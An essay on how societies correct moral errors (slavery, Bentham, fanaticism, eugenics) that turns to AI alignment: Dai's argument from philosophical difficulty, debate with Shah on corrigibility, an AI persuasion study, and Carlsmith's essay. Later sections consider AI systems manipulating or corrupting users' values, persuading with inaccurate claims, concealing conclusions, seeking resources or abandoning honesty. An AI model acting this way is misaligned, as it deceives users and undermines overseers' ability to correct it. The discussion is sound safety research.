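Aristotle could have checked whether slaves really were bad at making decisions. A slave called Pasion had worked in an Athenian bank, won his freedom and become one of the richest men in the city. Slaves who were never allowed to make decisions might well have seemed bad at it, but slavery would have been the cause.

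The argument would fail even if the second step were true. Children can't deliberate well either, but Aristotle thought that parents should rule them for the children's good, whereas a master rules mainly for his own benefit. Someone who can't manage his life may need a guardian, but it doesn't follow that anyone may own him, sell him and live off his work.

Aristotle held that some people are natural slaves, but he admitted that victors in war often enslave people who aren't. He also recommended promising all slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they are better off with a master. Yet he never concluded that most of the slavery around him was unjust. He seems to have started from the conviction that slavery was acceptable and found a principle to fit it, which is a danger of narrow reflective equilibrium. At Valladolid in 1550, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda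 used the same principle to defend the conquest of the Americas.

### What changed minds about slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. He was deeply religious, but according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about the slave trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He published a pamphlet against it in 1788, thirty-four years after he left the sea.

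The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition with Newton's story. She thinks powerful people rarely correct moral errors by reasoning alone, because they benefit from them. She gives more credit to contention, in which people make demands that the powerful can't easily ignore. In 1792, for example, opponents of the slave trade sent Parliament 519 petitions, and several hundred thousand people gave up West Indian sugar. She also credits experiments in living, in which people try out a new rule and see whether everyone affected can accept it.

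In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson says that moral principles are those that people can will together, so a slave who ran away was showing that he didn't accept the rules. This is why she counts such actions as evidence. American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than factory workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to become slaves.

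In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) also examines what arguments achieved without such pressure. She finds that American abolitionists got little from the Golden Rule, because slaveholders accepted it but disputed what it implied. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists either, since many white people on both sides shared racist and Biblical premises. Even a philosopher who opposed slavery could reason badly about it. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1781 that slavery violated the slaves' rights, but proposed a scheme that would have kept most of them enslaved for decades. He demanded immediate equal rights for women, however, and Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

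There is also good evidence that arguments prompted the campaign against the slave trade. In 1785, Cambridge University set an essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student who knew little about the subject, entered to win the prize. After winning, he concluded on the way to London that if his essay was true, somebody should put an end to the slave trade. Two years later he helped found the committee that organised the campaign. Most of the other founders were Quakers, and Quakers in America had spent decades persuading one another to give up their slaves.

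The American South wasn't a fair test of whether argument can correct moral error. The legal scholar David Richards points out that repressing free speech deprived the South of reasonable public discussion of slavery. In 1835, for instance, a crowd in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets that had arrived by post.

Anderson's best evidence also depends partly on argument. A slave's escape refutes the claim that slaves are content, but only for someone who hears about it and draws the conclusion. Arguments probably convinced a small number of people first, many of whom had little to lose, and contention then made everyone else pay attention. Newton needed that contention, but there might have been no campaign to disturb him without people like Clarkson, whom argument had already convinced.

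In some cases, people changed their theories to suit a conviction they already had. Oshatz (2008) describes moderate American Protestants who opposed slavery but couldn't find a Bible verse that condemned slavery in itself. They concluded that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin, which required a theory of moral progress that their churches considered deeply unorthodox. A defender of wide reflective equilibrium could call this a success, because a firm judgement about slavery improved a background theory, but Aristotle also fitted a theory to a firm judgement, in his case one in favour of slavery.

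Contention has a similar weakness. In 1780, tens of thousands of people signed a petition demanding that Parliament restore legal restrictions on Catholics, and days of rioting followed. The petitioners were as serious as the abolitionists. Someone who counts mass protest as evidence needs a way to tell when the protesters are right. Anderson's answer is that everyone affected must have a say, which Catholics in 1780 did not. Experiments in living also need a standard of success. After Jamaican slaves gained their freedom, sugar production fell sharply, and planters considered the experiment a failure. Many of the freed people preferred to farm their own land. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of work helped shape what their societies understood by freedom.

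Historians have not agreed on how much weight to give any of these causes. General opposition to slavery took some 150 years to grow into a widespread movement, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discussed in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, so moral objections alone don't explain why the British campaign began when it did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for the campaign. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) notes that nobody in the late 1780s could have predicted how fast it would spread.

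The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, soon after a huge slave revolt in Jamaica and a reform of parliamentary elections, and it paid the slaveholders £20 million. We can't tell whether the revolt or the antislavery petitions mattered more, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

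### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, at a time when English courts could hang men for it. He wrote that he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find a good enough reason for such severity, and had found none. His argument changed no laws and for a long time persuaded almost nobody.

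Bentham went through the supposed harms of sex between men one at a time. He argued that the men consented and enjoyed themselves, so they weren't victims. Some writers claimed that the practice made men weak, but he pointed out that it had been common among Greeks and Romans, who were formidable soldiers. Others claimed that it would reduce the population. He answered that men can father many more children than women can bear, and that anyone who would burn men for failing to reproduce ought to roast monks over a slow fire. He concluded that most people were disgusted by the act and had mistaken their disgust for a reason to punish it.

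Bentham's argument about sex looks like a real correction, because we can recognise the mistakes he identified without first assuming that he was right. His opponents held false beliefs about soldiers and population. They also inferred "the law should forbid this" from "this disgusts me", an inference they wouldn't have accepted about food.

But Bentham never published the essay, because he feared that anyone who defended such men would fall under suspicion himself. It first appeared in print in 1978. Parliament had already legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, ten years after a government committee argued that private morality was not the law's business. His case therefore doesn't support the idea that good arguments spread by themselves, but it does show that someone in eighteenth-century England could find the error by thinking about it. Men who loved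 men had probably found it too, but they had even more reason than he did to leave no record.

Bentham's defense of sex between men doesn't show that his method is reliable. Immanuel Kant thought at least as carefully in the same period and condemned sex between men as a violation of humanity in one's own person. Bentham also used reasoning similar to that in his defense to argue that killing a newborn baby causes little harm, since the baby doesn't know what it is losing and nobody old enough to understand the crime need fear for his own life. Most people now admire his view of sex between men and reject his view of infanticide. If we praised his reflection only for the view we admire, we would be judging his method by a result we had selected.

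### Reasoning further into an error

As a young communist, Lev Kopelev helped seize grain from starving Ukrainian peasants in the winter of 1932–33. In his memoirs he describes hearing children scream as his group searched their homes. He felt sorry for them, but told himself that he mustn't give in to "debilitating pity", because history required what he was doing. When his principle conflicted with a strong judgement, he gave up the judgement, as philosophers do when they bite a bullet.

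The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published on LessWrong in February 2026, treats such people as fanatics. It defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, counting only intentional mass killing. Of the other two, it attributes the Congo under King Leopold mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between states.

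This finding is weaker than it sounds. The definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use violence, so we should expect to find fanatics wherever there is mass killing. The essay also estimates that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views today. Nearly all of them will never kill anyone, so fanatical beliefs must need other conditions to lead to atrocities. Those it lists include political instability, historical grievances and competition for power, which it finds in essentially every case.

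The order of events suggests that beliefs mattered, at least among leaders. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, so he can't have invented them to justify what he later did. Regimes also sometimes harmed themselves by acting on their ideology. The Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists and dismissed relativity as "Jewish physics", which is hard to explain if they cared only about power.

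Conviction explains less about many of the people who did the killing in the Holocaust. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward at first. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the battalion, thought most of the others went along mainly because they didn't want to let their comrades down. Daniel Goldhagen read the same records and thought the men killed because they hated Jews. If Browning is right, correcting the men's philosophical views would have done little unless it also made them willing to stand apart from the group.

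Where conviction did matter, the mistakes were often factual. Many Nazis believed that Jews were conspiring to control the world, and some historians think Stalin ordered the mass arrests of 1937–38 partly because he feared traitors in a coming war. Ordinary evidence could have refuted these beliefs, but a factual belief becomes almost as hard to test as a philosophical one when the believer treats all contrary evidence as the enemy's work. Kopelev's mistake was more clearly philosophical. He could see that the children were starving, and he could not have learned from further observation that a better future doesn't justify starving them.

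The essay expresses doubt that idealised reflection would correct people like this. A religious fanatic who became more the person he wished to be might become more devout, and might regard any change to God's word as heresy. Kopelev offers some hope because he eventually rejected communism. But he had first served in a terrible war, protested against the Red Army's treatment of German civilians and spent years in prison for protesting, so it would be hard to attribute his change of mind to reflection alone.

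The essay also reports a survey about extreme retribution. Of 3,082 people in six countries, 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. Respondents weren't representative of their countries, and many gave inconsistent answers to strange hypothetical questions. Nobody asked them to consider arguments about free will or desert, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

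A reader who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that confident people who consider themselves rational and benevolent can be dangerous too. The reader cited the Indonesian killings of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people were murdered. Western governments encouraged the killings because they thought they were defending freedom.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

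Slavery, the punishment of gay men and the Nazi genocide are easy to call errors because nearly everyone reading about them already agrees that they were. This makes it harder to learn from history how reflection works. If we count past changes as progress because they moved towards our own views, history will seem to lead to those views, whatever they are. A slaveholder in 1850 could have used the same method to write a history of progress in which people gradually overcame foolish objections to slavery.

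We also forget cases where reflection went wrong. In the 1920s, many scientists and social reformers supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They thought they had reasoned their way past sentiment and superstition. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that let Virginia sterilise people it considered unfit, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. The only dissenter on the Court was Pierce Butler, a Catholic, whose church taught that the state had no right to do this. A study of moral reformers that included Clarkson but left out the eugenicists would make reflection look far more reliable than it was.

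Prohibition is a useful case because Americans tried it and rejected it within thirteen years. Its supporters, many of whose leaders had also opposed slavery, argued, marched and petitioned for decades before winning a constitutional ban on alcohol. After living under the ban, voters got rid of it, so experience corrected a policy that argument and contention had produced. Slaves could not end slavery this way because they could not vote.

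### Williams on wrongs we haven't noticed

Most people accept that earlier societies did terrible things while thinking well of themselves. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, infers that we are probably doing the same. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

Williams first argues by induction that we are probably committing grave wrongs without realising it. Almost every past society did so, and we are in much the same position, since they were confident in their values too. He notes that the Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams assumes that moral realism is true, and he admits that he isn't a historian and is relying largely on his own impressions.

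Past societies made serious moral errors, which suggests that ours does too. This evidence is weaker than the number of societies implies, because they weren't independent of each other. Many ancient societies kept slaves, for example, but they also traded with each other, copied each other and fought the same kinds of war. We may also differ from them in important ways, since many people today can publish their complaints and a Roman slave couldn't, though animals and future generations still can't. These points make the conclusion less certain, but they aren't a reason to think we are the first society to get everything important right.

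Another objection is that past errors came mostly from ignorance of facts, and that we now know far more. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* reports that Beckstead, a philosopher who made a similar induction, considers this objection. Ignorance explains some cases, such as the belief that sex between men would empty the country, but not others. Condorcet knew enough to demand immediate freedom for slaves, and Kopelev could see what he was doing.

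A more puzzling difficulty is that the induction relies on the values it gives us reason to doubt. We think the Romans were wrong because our values condemn them. If our values are unreliable, perhaps the Romans were right about some things. But where we and the Romans contradict each other, a realist has to say that at least one of us is wrong. This shows that a whole society can be confident and mistaken, though it doesn't show that ours is mistaken.

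One reader of a LessWrong post about Williams's article *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* objected that there is no single true standard by which later generations could condemn us. Williams agrees that rejecting moral realism would block his argument. But an idealising subjectivist could restate it by saying that many people in the past supported practices they would have rejected if they had corrected their own mistakes, and that we probably do too.

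Williams's second argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about prisons, world poverty and twelve other matters. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. That person should then think it more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is happening.

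The result depends heavily on how the possible errors are related. If no two could occur together, the chance of avoiding all of them would fall to 25 per cent, because fifteen risks of 5 per cent add up to 75 per cent. If they all depended on the same underlying question, so that either all of them occurred or none did, it would rise to 95 per cent. Williams thinks many of them exclude each other. For instance, we might be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. The result also depends on the starting figure, which he chose for illustration. With 99 per cent confidence in each of fifteen independent judgements, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 14 per cent, though that would still be alarming.

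We can't protect ourselves simply by avoiding whatever might be wrong. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, American society has tolerated about a million murders a year. If they have no moral importance, it has pressed huge numbers of women into having children they didn't plan for, out of a mistaken sense of duty. Williams therefore recommends finding our errors sooner and making it easier to act on what we find. Some of his suggestions are drastic, such as accepting less privacy so that researchers can collect more data, or spending less on prolonging the lives of the dying. He admits that such measures might also be mistakes we later need to undo.

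Williams's advice to keep laws easy to change is more persuasive. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment from restoring that power, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong and therefore opposed the amendment.

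## Why philosophical errors may matter for AI alignment

Americans could end Prohibition because they were still able to notice that it was a mistake and vote to repeal it. Powerful AI might take away both abilities. It could act on a mistaken value at an enormous scale before anyone noticed the mistake, or change the values of the people who would have noticed it. Wei Dai thinks this is a reason to worry about AI even if engineers learn to build systems that do what people ask.

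### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, sets out the worry in a short post. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A good long-term future requires getting a lot of philosophical questions right.
2. People find these questions hard to answer.
3. So people must answer them before building powerful AI, or build AI that can answer them, or keep their values intact for long enough to answer them later.
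4. Something is likely to go wrong with every known way of doing this.
5. So AI is less likely to lead to a good future than it would be if alignment were only a technical problem.

Suppose a company can run minds as software, and people wrongly decide that such minds can't suffer. The company could then create billions of miserable workers without anyone objecting. If people made the opposite mistake, they might give up a great deal to protect programs that feel nothing. An AI system that obeyed its owners perfectly wouldn't prevent either mistake.

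Dai at first saw only three ways for AI to go well in this respect. Other people then suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. The difficulties below come partly from the post and partly from his other writing.

| How AI could go well | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| People solve the important problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries without settling them |
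| People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in | Metaphilosophy is an unsolved philosophical problem too |
| AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulated people | People often reason badly, and a machine may copy only the part of their reasoning that they write down |
| Everyone halts technological progress before anyone colonises space, and people reflect for thousands or millions of years | Rivals would all have to agree to wait |
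| AI systems accept correction from their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right | The users' values have to survive until then, and their ignorance mustn't cause a disaster first |

Dai thinks that human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of cooperating make it hard to follow any of these without a serious mistake, though he doesn't claim that any is impossible. He also thinks we will probably need at least a hundred years. Even that, though far less than millions, would be hard to arrange.

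Shmi, a reader whose field is physics, distrusts lists that claim to cover every way something could happen, because they often reflect a lack of imagination. He mentioned a flaw in the equations of particle physics that seemed unavoidable and led Soviet physicists to reject a whole approach for years. Others kept working on it and produced the most precise theory in physics, although its mathematics is still inconsistent. Perhaps AI researchers can also do well enough without settling the foundations. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways people had thought of so far, and that their failure to find an easy one is some evidence that the problem is hard. The physicists could trust a flawed theory because its predictions matched their measurements, but philosophers have no measurement that shows whether it is wrong to switch off a software mind.

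William_S, another reader, suggested that people might have to solve very hard philosophical problems to get the best possible future, but far fewer to get a fairly good one. For example, our descendants might live happy lives on many planets and never find out that they could have achieved something vastly more valuable. Dai agreed that there is a significant chance we will get lucky in this way, but he didn't want to rely on it. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to work harder on philosophy, because a lot of value is at stake, but not as proof that we are doomed without it.

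William_S's distinction weakens the first premise considerably. People could avoid creating billions of miserable software minds without knowing whether such minds can suffer, by deciding not to create any until they knew more. But this takes restraint, which competing companies may not have, and people would first have to recognise that the question is serious.

### Correctable AI and careful overseers

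Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful about corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that helps people correct it and doesn't resist when they change it or switch it off. Shah thought that if engineers could build such systems, and enough of the people overseeing them cared about philosophy, those people would eventually solve the philosophical problems. He was very uncertain about this and thought the question was more about humans than about AI.

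Dai replied that this plan also needs a way to prevent AI systems from corrupting people's values, whether on someone's instructions or by accident. Suppose the shopkeeper's daughter asks an AI assistant every evening whether the burglar deserves to suffer. If its developers trained it to please her, it might keep giving her better arguments for what she already feels, and she could become much more vengeful without anyone intending it.

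Shah thought policy could deal with deliberate corruption by changing people's incentives, though he agreed that corrigible AI doesn't clearly solve the problem. He was less worried about accidental corruption, because careful overseers will know that values can drift and can tell a corrigible system to avoid causing this.

Dai gave several reasons why this might not be enough. Companies compete for customers, so their systems will probably obey the customer, who may not be careful. If the companies kept control instead, a few people would have enormous power, which could corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this was a problem but hoped governments would stop ordinary users from seriously harming everyone else.

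Even an overseer who wants to be careful might not know how. If an AI system is unsure what she would want, it can ask her, but the question may change what she wants. Shah pointed out that she might have thought of the same question without AI. He suggested that she and the system could first develop a theory of value corruption, with the system holding back its riskier questions until then. But without the theory, it may be hard to tell which questions are risky.

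Much of the disagreement between Shah and Dai was about whether AI will help as much with philosophy as with technology. Shah expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, and he thought the large amount of philosophy online might even give philosophy an advantage. Dai answered that there is far more scientific writing, and that scientists can check their results against experiments, so developers can push AI much harder in science before it goes wrong. He added that customers pay more for technical ability. He accepted that AI might become good at philosophy anyway, since humans somehow did, and Shah agreed that counting on this seems risky. Dai also asked how we would know whether a system that appeared good at philosophy was helping us or leading us into error.

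Shah was also hopeful because, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has led people into situations their morality couldn't handle. But he admitted that this wasn't a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited those values and would probably approve of them.

### An experiment on AI persuasion

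In 2019, Dai and Shah could only guess how good AI would be at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly connected each participant to a human persuader or an AI system, such as a version of Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok, without saying which. They exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

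The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

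| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which AI led the same group by 6.0 points before they were coached. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

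The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants couldn't easily tell the two apart. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no connection with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

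This matters more for value corruption than the victory over the debaters. Someone who changes her mind because she learned relevant facts may have corrected a mistake, but if false claims would have convinced her just as well, her agreement is poor evidence that the reasons were good. Philosophical competence includes the ability to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and these participants had trouble even with claims they could have looked up.

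Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to AI and about 7p more after talking to a professional canvasser, but neither effect was detectable in a second donation decision about four and a half months later.

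The results support Dai's worry about deliberate corruption more than his worry about accidents, because the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade. Opinions about policy are also probably easier to shift than a conviction like the daughter's. A single conversation doesn't remake a person's values. But many people talk to AI systems every week, and the study leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

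### Carlsmith on extending concepts to new cases

Shah suggested that the basic problem is that people's moral judgement becomes less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which progress keeps creating. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, develops a similar idea in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026).

A system generalises out of distribution when it applies what it learned in familiar cases to cases unlike any it has seen. Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy does the same with human concepts. For example, we know how to apply "honest" to a shopkeeper who gives the wrong change, but it is less clear what honesty requires of an AI system that can predict how each of a million people will misunderstand the same true sentence. Philosophers usually extend a concept to a new case by seeking reflective equilibrium, which can mean revising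 our judgements about the old cases too.

If we want AI systems to be honest and helpful, they will often have to apply the concepts of honesty and helpfulness in situations that no human has faced, sometimes without being able to ask anyone. Developers can test a system only where its mistakes are harmless, but it also has to behave well where they would cause harm.

There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. People who share a moral outlook might extend it to this case in different ways, and perhaps no fact makes one of them right. We could still care a lot about having AI systems extend our concepts as we would, which is why he calls the aim "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. He acknowledges that humans differ in how they extend concepts, and compares the question of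 whose philosophy AI should follow to that of whose values it should have.

He divides the task into capability and disposition. A system has the capability if it can do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and do it well. It has the disposition if it actually reasons that way when deciding what to do. He expects highly advanced AI to have the capability by default. A system much cleverer than us would know how we would extend our idea of honesty, but it might not care. Most of the work is therefore instilling the disposition, although capability could still be a problem if it came too late for people to use.

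Developers already find it hard to get good work out of AI on questions whose answers they can't check, and philosophy may be the hardest case. They can compare forecasts with what happens later and test an argument for a system's safety in low-stakes settings. In ethics, they can find out whether people come to agree, but not whether the people who agree are right.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks we can leave most philosophical questions until later. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and help people become wiser than an AI that rules the universe forever, whose values would have to be almost exactly right. An instruction-following system needs a concept of honesty that works in the cases it will meet, not in every imaginable case. It is also less likely to end up in strange cases if it treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible.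 And it doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives.

Many philosophical mistakes do limited damage. People have disagreed for decades about whether a fetus is a person, so many of them must be wrong, yet society still functions. Carlsmith worries most about mistakes that put us permanently on the wrong path. He argues that we have never known in advance where history would lead, and that we need only take the next few steps well.

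This answers part of Dai's argument, because people don't have to solve the great problems before building AI if they can keep working on them afterwards. But they can only do so if AI doesn't manipulate them, and Carlsmith treats manipulation as an exception to his advice to wait. We can easily recognise brainwashing, but we have no clear account of when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. An advanced AI system may be able to predict and control people's reactions much better than a parent can predict a child's. Carlsmith thinks that if such systems ended up manipulating people everywhere, the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

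The system often couldn't solve this problem by asking people. They might not understand the situation, or there might be no time to explain it. The system might also predict that they would say yes to one description and no to another. Even philosophers' answers depended on the wording in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Asking a philosopher wouldn't be enough to find out what she wanted, because the system's choice of wording could change her answer. Showing her both versions might not solve this, because their order could also affect what she said.

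Carlsmith would like developers to build AI that is safe in obvious ways, then use it to work on subtler questions. He admits that manipulation doesn't fit this sequence, because the AI helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

Dai welcomed the essay but thought it underestimated the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and a system that becomes very good at winning people's approval may do so by exploiting their weaknesses. In the persuasion experiments, people rated the AI systems' arguments as stronger when the systems were free to write more, which makes this concern more concrete. Dai also pointed out that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict each other. Developers may have to impose one tradition on everyone or copy the whole range of human views, including the mistakes, and he finds neither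 acceptable.

He also fears that AI could overtake people in most fields while its philosophy lags behind, and that people would notice too late to stop. He still raised this possibility in a June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the same organisation, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful that AI can do good philosophy, but offers no guarantee. Bentham's Bulldog says the biggest part of the challenge is the lack of a way to verify answers.

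### Whether alignment and philosophical competence conflict

Carlsmith hopes for AI that is both good at philosophy and safe. Dai has more recently argued that these aims may conflict:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or whether any of them are objectively right, so anyone who reasons well about this should be uncertain.
2. On some views that deserve to be taken seriously, an AI system should not always serve people. If moral realism is true, it should probably do what is right even where people want something else. If everyone ought to follow their own idealised values, the system's might differ from any human's.
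3. So a system that reasons well can't be sure that it ought to serve people. It might prefer to acquire resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes and decide later what to do.
4. Training a system to be reliably on people's side discourages it from thinking this way.
5. So the training may damage its philosophical reasoning or lead it to conceal its conclusions.

For example, a system might come to believe that there are no moral facts because this is the easiest way to be sure that serving people isn't wrong. Or it might discuss moral uncertainty intelligently but never apply it to its own values. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, since a system that understood philosophy better than its overseers would have to accept correction from people who were wrong about important matters.

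Other writers share some of this worry. Carlsmith mentions that a system committed to honesty might reflect, decide that honesty is misguided or matters less than something else, and start deceiving people. Dale and Saad recommend evolutionary debunking arguments as test cases for alignment, because a system that abandons its values when presented with one is probably vulnerable to other influences too.

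But a system could doubt that serving people is right and still serve them reliably, just as a nurse may not know whether moral realism is true and still never neglect a patient. The conflict arises only if the doubt affects what the system does. Dai explicitly assumes designs in which philosophical beliefs can influence motives, and he thinks current AI systems are like this.

One of Dai's readers suggested dividing the work among several systems. One could do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, another could use the results to plan for human institutions, and others could just follow instructions. The first system would then have less reason to hide its conclusions. But people would still have to judge its arguments, and they can mistake a persuasive argument for a good one even if the system that wrote it has no goals. Dai is unsure how much his own argument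 should change anyone's expectations.

### Philosophy without feedback

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) asks why almost nobody else works on these problems. One person Dai knew expected the first developers of aligned AI to gain a large lead, copy human minds into computers and let the copies do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but was too busy to write it up, and Dai wasn't reassured by either.

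Connor Leahy replied that "metaphilosophy" is a hopelessly broad term, because people arrive at it by thinking hard enough about any problem. He suspects there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. He thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing them against reality. He was building a company at the time, and expected to clear up more of his confusions that way than by thinking in isolation. Another reader in the discussion would start with a theory of agents instead, and suspects that "philosophy" is only our name for subjects where people haven't agreed on what counts as success.

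Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up by building a company. Leahy answered that acting and failing had taught him more about his own values than reading could have in the same time. He added that even physicists have to build enormous machines to get evidence about fundamental questions.

Some historical evidence supports Leahy. According to Elizabeth Anderson, petitions, boycotts and escapes did more to correct slaveholding societies than argument alone. But no company's results will show whether a burglar deserves to suffer, or which of two copies a woman should care about. If Leahy is right that people reason badly without feedback, questions like these are at least as hard as Dai says. It would also be unwise to trust an AI system's answers just because the people who trained it found them convincing.

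Dai's worry about value corruption also doesn't need the broad term. It requires only that people sometimes can't tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive, and researchers can test whether this happens.

Leahy's other objection was about timing. He thought AI might kill everyone within a few years, so he put regulation first, partly because it would give people more time for philosophy. Dai answered that a pause might last only until engineers solved alignment, or seemed to have solved it. If they solved it quickly, people would have powerful, obedient AI and little time to work out what to do with it. Leahy agreed this would be extremely dangerous, but he thought every good future includes such a period, and that aligned AI could help people get through it. Dai said that, from a selfish point of view, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by aligned AI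 than of everyone dying.

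## Tests of philosophical and moral reasoning in AI models

Philosophers disagree about whether a burglar deserves to suffer and about what would settle the question, so no program can check an AI model's answer the way it can check every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. People who test models on philosophy therefore score whether a model's answers fit together, whether it mentions the considerations an expert would mention, or whether it agrees with experts about which arguments are good. A model could do well on all of these measures and still give false answers.

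### Asking the same question twice

Consistency is the easiest to test, because two contradictory answers can't both be right, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used this fact to compare models with people. In their first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and did so more strongly than people.

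Favouring inaction needn't be a mistake, since many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die. The second study, with nearly 500 people, therefore changed the wording of the questions while keeping the physical act the same. For example, a model might answer no when a woman asks whether she should tell the police that her brother robbed a shop, and no again when she asks whether she should keep quiet, which gives her contradictory advice. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, but GPT-4o and people didn't. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases when the dilemmas were closer to everyday life, and people did not.

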